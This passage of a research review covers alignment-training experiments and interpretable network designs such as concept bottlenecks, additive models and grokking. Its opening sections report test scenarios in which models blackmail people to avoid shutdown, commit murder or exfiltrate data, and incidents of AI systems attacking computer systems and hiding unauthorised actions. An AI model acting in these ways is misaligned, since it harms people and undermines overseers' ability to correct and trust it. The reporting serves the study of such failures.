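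The results also depend on which model writes the training answers, even when every version contains reasons. The trained model scored 2.03 for concern when GPT-4.1 had rewritten the animal-welfare answers, compared with 1.65 when Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the trained model, had rewritten them. But the GPT-4.1 rewrites also lowered accuracy more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy was between 73% and 74% before this training, 67.5% after training on Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites, and between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. De la Fuente and Conmy suspect that text unlike the model's own disrupts its reasoning.

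Variety is another possible explanation. The advice came from many principles and many types of request, whereas the near-copies all had the same structure. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety can help without any added reasons. They took ordinary conversations from Claude's reinforcement learning, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Performance on the test dilemmas then improved slightly but significantly faster. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) likewise report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own responses, so broad improvement may not require training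 texts that spell out the reasons.

The model may also have started to write out better reasons before acting. In one sample, a model without the advice training calls blackmail an ethical grey area and decides to use it. In the same scenario, a model with the training lists five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics and accepts the shutdown. If the written reasoning causes the better choice, as the stated rule seems to cause the boxing, the improvement might shrink when the model has to act without writing out its reasoning first, but it should remain if training changed the model's dispositions more deeply.

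### Documents with the opposite message

Training on documents about good AIs might work simply because it makes a model think of safety more often. Researchers can test this by training another model on documents about bad AIs. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports such an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and later training for particular tasks. One version was midtrained on about 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another on the same number in which AIs choose the misaligned one. Each document also includes the AI's reason for avoiding the alternative. A third version skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

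As expected, the version midtrained on aligned documents scored highest on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, and the version midtrained on misaligned documents scored lowest. On seven conversational tests less similar to the documents, the two midtrained versions scored about the same on five. The version with the aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario but worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version without midtraining on all seven. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

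OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more salient, regardless of what the documents said about it. This would closely parallel the regularisation effect, since the extra training helps but its content hardly matters. The finding weakens the case for training on stories about AIs, but it does not directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues. Their documents described the principles and character that Claude should have, as well as fictional scenarios, and they then trained the model as an assistant, in some versions with data chosen for harmlessness. Training a model on documents about a constitution with the opposite values, followed by the same later training, would show how much of their result depends on the documents' content.

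### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed a method called Model Spec Midtraining. A model first trains on documents about a specification, which sets out how it should think and behave, and then on example responses that follow it. In the version that de la Fuente and Conmy re-tested, the specification is a philosophy of impermanence. A model that accepts its own impermanence should have less reason to harm anyone in order to survive. Claude wrote the example responses, about 10,000 in total, from this point of view and included its reasoning.

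De la Fuente and Conmy compared two models based on Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. One was trained only on the demonstrations, and the other was trained on the documents first. They averaged the rate of misbehaviour across two kinds of scenario, one in which the model could commit murder and one in which it could exfiltrate data. The original Qwen3-32B misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of runs.

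| Training | Murder | Exfiltration | Average | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 56.6% |

The documents lowered the average only by reducing exfiltration, and murder became slightly more common. Both models did much worse on GPQA than the original, which scored about 70%. In further experiments without the documents, de la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of this loss by mixing about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to general requests into the demonstrations from the start. Misbehaviour stayed low, at 4.0%.

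The documents also seemed to make the behaviour more durable. When the team continued training both models on harmless general requests, the model trained without the documents lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, compared with up to 39% for the model trained with them. The team ran this comparison only once for each model, and it can't separate the effect of explaining the specification from the effect of reading more text on the same subject.

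### Limits in released models

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had used their methods on every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 never took the harmful action in the test dilemmas. If Anthropic kept using the methods, they did not prevent all serious misbehaviour in later models, but we can't tell from the incidents how those models would have behaved without them.

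Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained when the training also included high-quality responses in line with the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned to describe Claude's values better than to treat them as their own.

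## Networks designed to be interpretable

A model trained to explain its outputs can still give explanations that don't match how it computes them. A network that is interpretable by design is meant to prevent this by making the readable part a step in the computation. Some of these designs lose less accuracy than ordinary models on out-of-distribution data. But each also adds a restriction, prior knowledge or extra labels, any of which could explain the gain, rather than interpretability itself.

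### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model consists of two maps:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The input x might be a photograph of a bird. The map g is a deep network that outputs a score for each named concept, such as "black wing". The map f, often a single linear layer, predicts the species from those scores. A person can read the scores and the weights in f, but g is as opaque as any other deep network.

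In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained two maps, g, which predicts concepts from the input, and f, which predicts the label from the concepts. They did this in three ways. Independent training fits g and f separately, and f learns from the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on the scores g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

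To test the models under distribution shift, they cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and they shuffled these backgrounds among the species for testing. The table also shows errors for models trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Model | Error, original photographs | Error, shuffled backgrounds |
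|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Concept labels but no bottleneck | 16.2% | not reported |

Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so a black wing appears against many backgrounds. In the training set, the background still determines the species and therefore every concept. But a rule that detects black wings from the background must cover every background where a black-winged species appears, which makes this shortcut harder to learn. The bottlenecks' 48% error suggests that they still learned the shortcut to some extent.

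The most important figure missing from the table is the shuffled-background result for the network in the bottom row. That network received the same concept labels as the bottlenecks but could bypass them when predicting the species. Without its result, nobody can tell whether the bottleneck or the labels caused the difference. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same 112 attributes by majority vote, so the labels held a lot of information about each species that the standard network never received. They also warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

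Their theoretical analysis shows how much such labels can be worth on ID data. Suppose that k concepts are noisy linear functions of d inputs, and the target is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With a large training set, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, as a share of the standard model's, is at most:

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise variances of the concepts and the target. If there are 100 times as many inputs as concepts and the target is ten times as noisy as the concepts, the limit is 0.1. The advantage comes from having few concepts with clean labels, and would be the same if the concepts had no names.

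An expert can correct a wrong score, and this benefit does depend on the names. When a network graded knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with the recorded labels.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In concept-task leakage, the scores contain information about the label that no concept on the list describes. In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept contains information about another.

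Leakage can go unnoticed, as the earlier two-feature example shows. In that example, the core feature x_c is right 90% of the time and the shortcut x_s reverses in testing. Suppose the unit named after the core feature outputs 0.7x_c + 0.3x_s. Its score is ±1 when the features agree and ±0.4 when they disagree. The sign always matches the core feature, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the leak. But f can recover the shortcut from the size of the score. If f keeps the sign of scores of ±1 and reverses the sign of scores of ±0.4, it is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. Rounding the scores to ±1 would stop the leak, and using the sign alone would then give 90% accuracy in both training and testing.

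Long lists of concepts make leakage easier. Bénard and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 bottleneck that used about 50 concepts for each of the ten classes, when the recommended number is around five. They also attribute leakage to linear versions of f, in which correlated concepts compensate for one another.

Some designs deliberately pass on more information than the concepts themselves, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having an expert correct the concepts on OOD images. Once every concept had been corrected, a plain bottleneck did as well on noisy images as on clean ones, but an embedding model remained significantly worse on the noisy images because its vectors still contained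 information from the noise.

Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the network is unsure about a concept:

v = v̄ + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

The vector v̄ is the same for every image, r(x) is specific to the image, and H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability p that the concept is present. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the model drops r(x) completely. At p = 0.99, H is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of r(x). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong alternatives on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. A familiar shortcut could still affect the prediction through r(x), because it might make the network confident about the concept.

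Newer concept bottleneck models don't need concept labels for individual images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three that use features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Two take their concepts from lists of words and the third from clusters of image fragments. The team damaged the test images with noise, fog, missing pixels and other corruptions. At the most severe level, average accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet and from 75–78% to 16–29% on bird photographs.

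The damage also changed the highest-scoring concept in 82–91% of the ImageNet images, although CLIP's features kept much of their original direction. The models still listed named concepts for each wrong answer, so a user would have had no obvious warning of the error.

Unlike the experiment with shuffled backgrounds, this study had as a control a linear classifier that used the same CLIP features without a bottleneck. The control was more accurate than all three bottlenecks, on clean and on damaged images. Here, restricting the model to concepts reduced accuracy and gave no protection against image damage. The result may differ from the earlier one because of the type of shift, since noise doesn't reverse a correlation, or because of the lack of human labels.

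Keeping only the most stable concepts recovered some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues damaged copies of the training images, measured how far each concept's score moved, and retrained f on clean images using only the concepts whose scores moved least. At a moderate level of damage, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full model, so the gain came from knowing which concepts were stable.

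### Additive models

A generalised additive model with pairs, or GA²M, predicts a number from a row of a table by adding up functions of one or two columns:

f(x) = β + Σ_i f_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} f_ij(x_i, x_j)

For house prices, f_i might be the effect of floor area and f_ij the joint effect of area and age. Each f_i can be plotted as a curve and each f_ij as a heat map, and these plots together are the whole model. A dataset with 10 columns gives 10 curves and 45 maps, but one with 100 columns gives 4,950 maps, which few people would read.

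*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) presents an interpretable model built from smooth curves called splines. On the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification.

They then created a diversity shift by cutting a connected region out of the middle of each dataset and using it as the test set. They chose the region with a search algorithm that looked for where a simple model, usually one based on nearest neighbours, did worst. The only model used for comparison in this test was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is among the strongest models on TALENT. They measured performance by R², which falls below 0 when a model does worse than always predicting the average.

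On 18 of 22 datasets, R² fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM. The average difference was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets account for much of this difference, and without them the average is 0.10. The additive model's largest advantage was on one of these two, a dataset of laptop prices, where both models had an R² below 0 on the OOD data and so were not useful.

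The choice of datasets also favoured the additive model. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out datasets on which both models had an R² below 0 on the OOD data. On two of these, both about computer activity, the additive model scored −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. A smooth curve can reach extreme values where no data constrain it, whereas a decision tree's predictions mostly stay near values in the training data. The result suggests that the additive model typically does better on OOD data but can fail much more badly.

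The restriction to one or two columns at a time is a good explanation for that advantage. Suppose the training data include medium-sized houses that are new or old, and small or large houses of medium age, but no houses of both medium size and medium age. The curves for size and age are still fitted to data across their full ranges, and only the combination is new. If the two effects are additive, the model will predict well for the missing combination. Dimitriadis and colleagues make a similar argument and also credit the smoothness of splines. A model could have either property without being readable, so a comparison with a smooth but unreadable model would help to separate these explanations.

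Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For regression, they created a shift by holding out one quarter of the range of target values for testing. For classification, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two.

In regression, two additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, remained the top three methods under shift. Decision trees dropped in rank, even though a small tree is about as readable as a model can be. A tree predicts averages of its training values, so it can't predict values in the top quarter when that quarter is missing from training. Simple linear models with a penalty on their weights held up better, but a more flexible polynomial version also dropped. The form of the restriction therefore mattered more than readability.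 Classification had no clear ranking. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show whether interpretable models generalise better than others.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, whose columns already have meanings. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels would need about 50 million pairwise maps, and a single pixel means nothing. Concepts could replace pixels as the inputs, and Bénard and colleagues use an additive model as f, the second map of a concept bottleneck. But the advantage would then depend on g scoring concepts reliably on OOD images, which the bottlenecks Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to do.

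### Prototypes and sparse weights

A prototype network compares parts of an image with learned examples. Its early layers turn the image into a grid of features, a prototype layer measures how closely any patch of the grid matches each prototype, and a linear layer adds up the matches for each class. A person can see from the matching patches, for instance, that a bird's head resembled the head of a known species. During training, one extra loss pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes it away from those of other classes.

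The thesis *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* tests this idea on unfamiliar kinds of image. The network sometimes relied on only one or two prototypes per class, leaving many unused. One method, ProDrop, hides the best-matching prototypes during training so that the network has to use others. Another, D-Transformers, computes its prototypes from sample images of each class and domain. On the three datasets with reported results, D-Transformers averaged 68.6% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training. It was better on one dataset and worse on two.

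DivCAM, which hides the features that a Grad-CAM map marks as most important, averaged 63.4% across five datasets. Ordinary training scored 63.3%, so there is almost no gain to attribute to readability. CORAL, a method that offers no explanations, scored 64.5%. The thesis notes that tuning how the learning rate changes during training often helped more than switching to a better method.

Another approach makes the connections inside a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For a narrow task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part of the model that was unnecessary for it. A person can then trace the remaining circuit step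 by step.

At a similar loss on ordinary text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Making the weights sparser produced more readable circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, although it remained difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These measurements don't show whether sparse models perform better on out-of-distribution data. If they do, the reason might be their shorter description, as in the Occam bound, which would help whether or not anyone read the circuits.

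### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that simple, readable models usually predict less accurately than complex ones. Cynthia Rudin disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that simple models often match complex ones when the inputs have clear meanings. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable. Analysts can also spot errors in a readable model and correct the data, which may make the final model more accurate.

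Evidence from tabular data mostly supports Rudin. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues found additive models competitive with five black-box models on 20 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues' own model also did well on the TALENT benchmark, though ten models ranked above it in regression. However, Billa and colleagues found that some interpretable methods took up to 100 times as long to train as simpler ones.

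On images, whether a bottleneck raises the error depends on which network it is compared with. In the arthritis task, joint and sequential bottlenecks had a lower error than the standard network, 0.418 compared with 0.441. But a network that received the concept labels without a bottleneck had an error of 0.425, so most of the gain probably came from the labels. On the original bird photographs, the joint bottleneck's error was 2.4 points above the standard network's and 3.7 points above that of the network with the same labels. A bottleneck can therefore seem harmless, or even helpful, when it is compared with a network that didn't receive the concept labels. Together with the results for CLIP features and sparse transformers, this suggests that Breiman's trade-off is often real for deep networks.

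Most of this dispute concerns ID accuracy. The equally accurate models in Rudin's argument may behave very differently on OOD data, as the two versions of the imaginary bank's loan model did when the tax rate changed. If a model is readable, an expert can check whether the evidence it uses should still hold elsewhere, and reject the model if not. This benefit depends on the expert's knowledge as well as the model's design, and comparisons that only train and score models don't measure it.

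## Whether networks that generalise better have more readable internals

Researchers have also asked whether ordinary networks that perform better, or more robustly, are easier to read. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that work on computer vision has focused almost entirely on explanation methods, and little on whether the models themselves are becoming more interpretable. The existing results are mixed, and depend on how researchers define readability and test performance.

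### Neurons that respond to one class

A neuron that is active only for pictures of cats is easy to label. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measure this property with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class activates the neuron equally and 1 if only one class activates it. It measures only one kind of readability. Suppose a neuron that detects fur has an activity of 1 for five classes of furry animal and 0 for five classes of vehicle. Then μ_rest is 4/9 and the index is only 0.38, although the neuron is easy to understand.

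Morcos and colleagues tested how much networks depend on individual neurons by switching neurons off in random order and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct ones. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various settings, those that lost accuracy more slowly tended to be more accurate on new in-distribution images (rank correlation 0.91). They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter.

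In the CIFAR-10 networks, switching off more selective neurons tended to do less harm; the correlation between selectivity and harm was −0.43. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activity within the network, made networks less dependent on single neurons and their neurons less selective.

This evidence suggests that networks generalise better when their neurons are less selective, but it is correlational, and batch normalisation changes much besides selectivity. Switching neurons off can also mislead, because removing one does little harm if others carry the same information, even when that information is essential. Removing a selective neuron also can't show whether the network needed to learn one at all, because the network learned to work with that neuron in place.

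Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by controlling selectivity during training:

loss = label loss − α · (average selectivity index)

A negative α lowers selectivity and a positive α raises it. For ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, α = −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy, but a smaller network could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy.

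This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlations because the networks differed only in α. The penalty might still have spread selectivity over combinations of neurons instead of reducing it, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. They found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

Trained networks may have class-selective neurons because such neurons were useful early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the data. Switching off selective neurons during this period does much more harm than switching them off later.

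The effect on unfamiliar images depends on what has changed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, applied the same loss and tested three kinds of difficult image:

- On images with 15 kinds of naturalistic damage, lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%.
- On images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, lowering selectivity made accuracy worse, and raising it helped.
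- On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, selectivity made no difference.

Training networks to be more robust also changed their selectivity. Training that helps with damaged images lowered it, while training against deliberately chosen changes raised it. These experiments used convolutional networks that are old and small by today's standards, so the results may not hold for current models.

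### Why adversarial training makes gradients readable

A change chosen to fool a network is called an adversarial perturbation, and it can be too small for a person to see. Adversarial training prepares a network for such changes. In the notation of Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, its objective is:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ_n max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(x_n + r, y_n; θ)

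The inner step looks for the change r, of size at most ε, that most increases the loss L on image x_n with label y_n. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice, training only approximates the inner step, usually with several steps of gradient ascent on the loss.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of such networks are much closer to what a person would expect. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain this with the idea that ordinary training hardly constrains how a network responds to changes that lead off the data manifold, the set of realistic images. Anders and colleagues used the same idea in their work on misleading maps.

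Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same brightness v in real images. The models 5x₁ − 4x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then both output v for every real image. The first has a confusing gradient map, with a strongly positive pixel next to a strongly negative one, while the second's map gives both pixels the same value. If an adversary can change each pixel by up to ε, the first model's output can move by 9ε but the second's by only ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which has the clearer map and is equally accurate on real images.

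Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of the gradient points off the manifold as:

‖∇f − ∇_on f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇_on f is the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. The share is 0.99 for the first model and 0 for the second. They prove that, for very small random noise, it equals the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from unrealistic changes.

They also prove that the best possible classifier has gradients only where the image contains information about the label, so a background unrelated to the label disappears from the gradient map. But in the training data, a shortcut also contains information about the label. By this argument, a network trained on the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH could have a clean, readable gradient map that highlights the metal token.

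To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at different strengths. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as a stand-in for the ideal classifier and compared the networks' gradients with its gradients. As robust training got stronger, the networks' gradients first became more like the diffusion model's and then less like them. Moderately robust networks were accurate and had readable gradients, whereas excessively robust ones had neither property.

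The two-pixel example shows why reducing sensitivity can lower accuracy. Once the model is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, it can become less sensitive only by shrinking both weights, which also weakens its response to v. In the experiments, accuracy fell steeply when networks became less sensitive to realistic changes as well as unrealistic ones.

The researchers intervened by varying the strength of training, and their results show that robust training can make gradients more readable. There is also some evidence of the reverse effect. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have more human-like gradients and found that doing so could make them more resistant to adversarial perturbations.

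### Small perturbations and new scanners

Resistance to small perturbations is a different property from good performance on other OOD data. A change of 0.01 in each pixel can't erase a bright metal token from an X-ray, so adversarial training at that strength doesn't penalise a network for relying on the token. It might even increase that reliance, because small changes can hide faint signs of disease more easily than they can hide the token. The selectivity experiments also show that an intervention can improve one kind of robustness while harming another.

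Kuijs, Jutzeler and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability Aware Model Training to Improve Robustness against Out-of-Distribution Magnetic Resonance Images*, measured both properties in small networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. They trained on brain scans from machines with a magnetic field of 3 tesla and tested on lower-quality scans from 1.5-tesla machines. To adversarial training they added a penalty on changes in the Grad-CAM map:

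λ · ½ (‖I(x, c₁) − I(x′, c₁)‖₁ + ‖I(x, c₂) − I(x′, c₂)‖₁)

I(x, c) is the map for class c, which is either "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", and x′ is the scan after an adversarial perturbation. The penalty is smaller when the map changes less, whether or not a doctor would find the map sensible.

With λ = 3, resistance to adversarial perturbations improved, and accuracy on the 1.5-tesla scans was 77%, compared with 74% for adversarial training alone. The network correctly identified more of the patients with the disease (78% instead of 76%) and more of those without it (75% instead of 71%), so the gain did not come simply from giving one diagnosis more often. It also did significantly better than a network with ordinary training, and nearly as well as one trained on scans from both types of machine.

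In this case the two kinds of robustness improved together, but the gain over adversarial training is equivalent to only about 11 of the 358 scans. Kuijs and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that the hospitals followed a common scanning protocol, which made the shift milder than it would be in practice. The evidence on readability is even weaker, consisting of two example scans on which the penalised network's maps picked out areas of brain tissue more precisely.

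### Accuracy and human-like maps

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tested 84 networks to see whether saliency maps became more human-like as accuracy improved, as they should if better vision models relied on the same evidence as people. The human maps came from an online game in which players revealed the parts of a photograph they thought would help a partner recognise the object. The alignment score is the rank correlation between a network's gradient map and the human map, expressed as a percentage of the agreement between two groups of people.

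DenseNet121 had the highest alignment score, 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, had an alignment score of 22%, the same as a network that was 63% accurate. Only half of the networks scored higher than a single average human map, which mostly marks the centre regardless of what is in the photograph.

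This is a correlation across networks that differ in design, size and training data. Fel and colleagues suggest that the best networks either have found useful evidence that people don't use or exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. If they exploit shortcuts, human-like maps would be a better sign of OOD performance than their correlation with ImageNet accuracy suggests, but the study did not test OOD accuracy.

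They then trained four networks to match the human maps. The loss puts the maps on a common scale, keeps only the above-average areas, and compares them at several levels of detail. For a vision transformer (ViT), alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. Two convolutional networks improved similarly, while a third became much more aligned but hardly more accurate.

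The rise in alignment alone is weak evidence, because the loss optimises the same kind of gradient map that the score uses, and networks can learn to produce false maps. A behavioural test is more convincing. People and networks judged whether a picture showed an animal when only some of the picture's important parts were visible. As the visible share changed, the guided networks' accuracy changed more like people's did, although the loss did not optimise for this.

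It is less clear that the human maps caused the rise in accuracy. Fel and colleagues confirmed that their training settings alone gave the published accuracy for two of the convolutional networks, but don't report this check for the ViT. They also don't report a control with random maps, a test that proved decisive in visual question answering.

### Whether people can recognise a network's features

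People may not be able to understand the features inside a network even if its saliency maps are human-like. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understand individual units by showing them images that strongly or barely activate a unit, then asking which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Across nine models, neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret.

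Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that this test is flawed because people can answer by elimination. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, instead of the expected 50%. Correcting for these baselines reverses the ranking of the two models.

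In their own test, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. A click scores 100 at the most active spot and 50 at a spot with average activity.

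The table gives the median scores, ImageNet accuracy, and agreement with people on which images look alike, both for fine distinctions between similar images and for broad categories of object. The accuracy and agreement figures come mainly from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same data. The bottom row comes from a separate study.

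| Model | Click score | ImageNet accuracy | Fine agreement | Broad agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (trained on labels) | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B (trained on labels) | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on human judgments | 86.8 | 77.0 | 95.5 | not reported |

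The four general-purpose models had less readable features than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. The ranking was similar when participants described features in words instead of clicking. The test may favour models trained on labels, though, because the team chose the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet's categories.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, and with six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant. All the correlations between performance and readability were negative for classification and for dividing images into labelled regions. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong positive link than against a trade-off.

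Features confined to a small area of the image were the easiest to interpret, and this property had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score. Broad agreement with people also predicted readability (0.84), but fine agreement did not (−0.41).

An intervention gave a different result for fine agreement. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared ordinary DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's fine-grained judgments of similarity. The click score rose from 71.2 to 86.8, with 119 participants across the three models tested. The two findings are compatible because fine agreement varied by only about 4 points among the six original models, too little to reveal much, whereas fine-tuning raised it by almost 9. Fine-tuning also made the features more compact, which may be the direct reason people could find them.

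When fine-tuning made DINOv2's features more readable, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. Fel and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they made networks more human-like, but they kept the label loss throughout training. DINOv2 was fine-tuned only on similarity judgments, and a simple classifier was then trained on its fixed features.

The comparison did not include OOD data, so the lower ImageNet score doesn't show how the fine-tuned model would perform on it. Colin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on similarity judgments improved robustness and learning from few examples. They also cite a 2024 study by Sundaram and colleagues, in which such training helped models estimate depth and count objects but could make them worse at classifying natural images.

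## Predicting behaviour on unseen data from a network's internals

Even if readable networks don't generalise better, a network's internals may help predict how it will generalise. These predictions are most useful when they need only ID data, since a developer who already has labelled OOD data can measure accuracy directly. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know which rules a network could have learned. In these networks, internal patterns often predict OOD behaviour, but they are not always part of the mechanism that produces it.

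### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking.

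By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by combining rotations:

1. It turns each input a into an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle.
2. It adds the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

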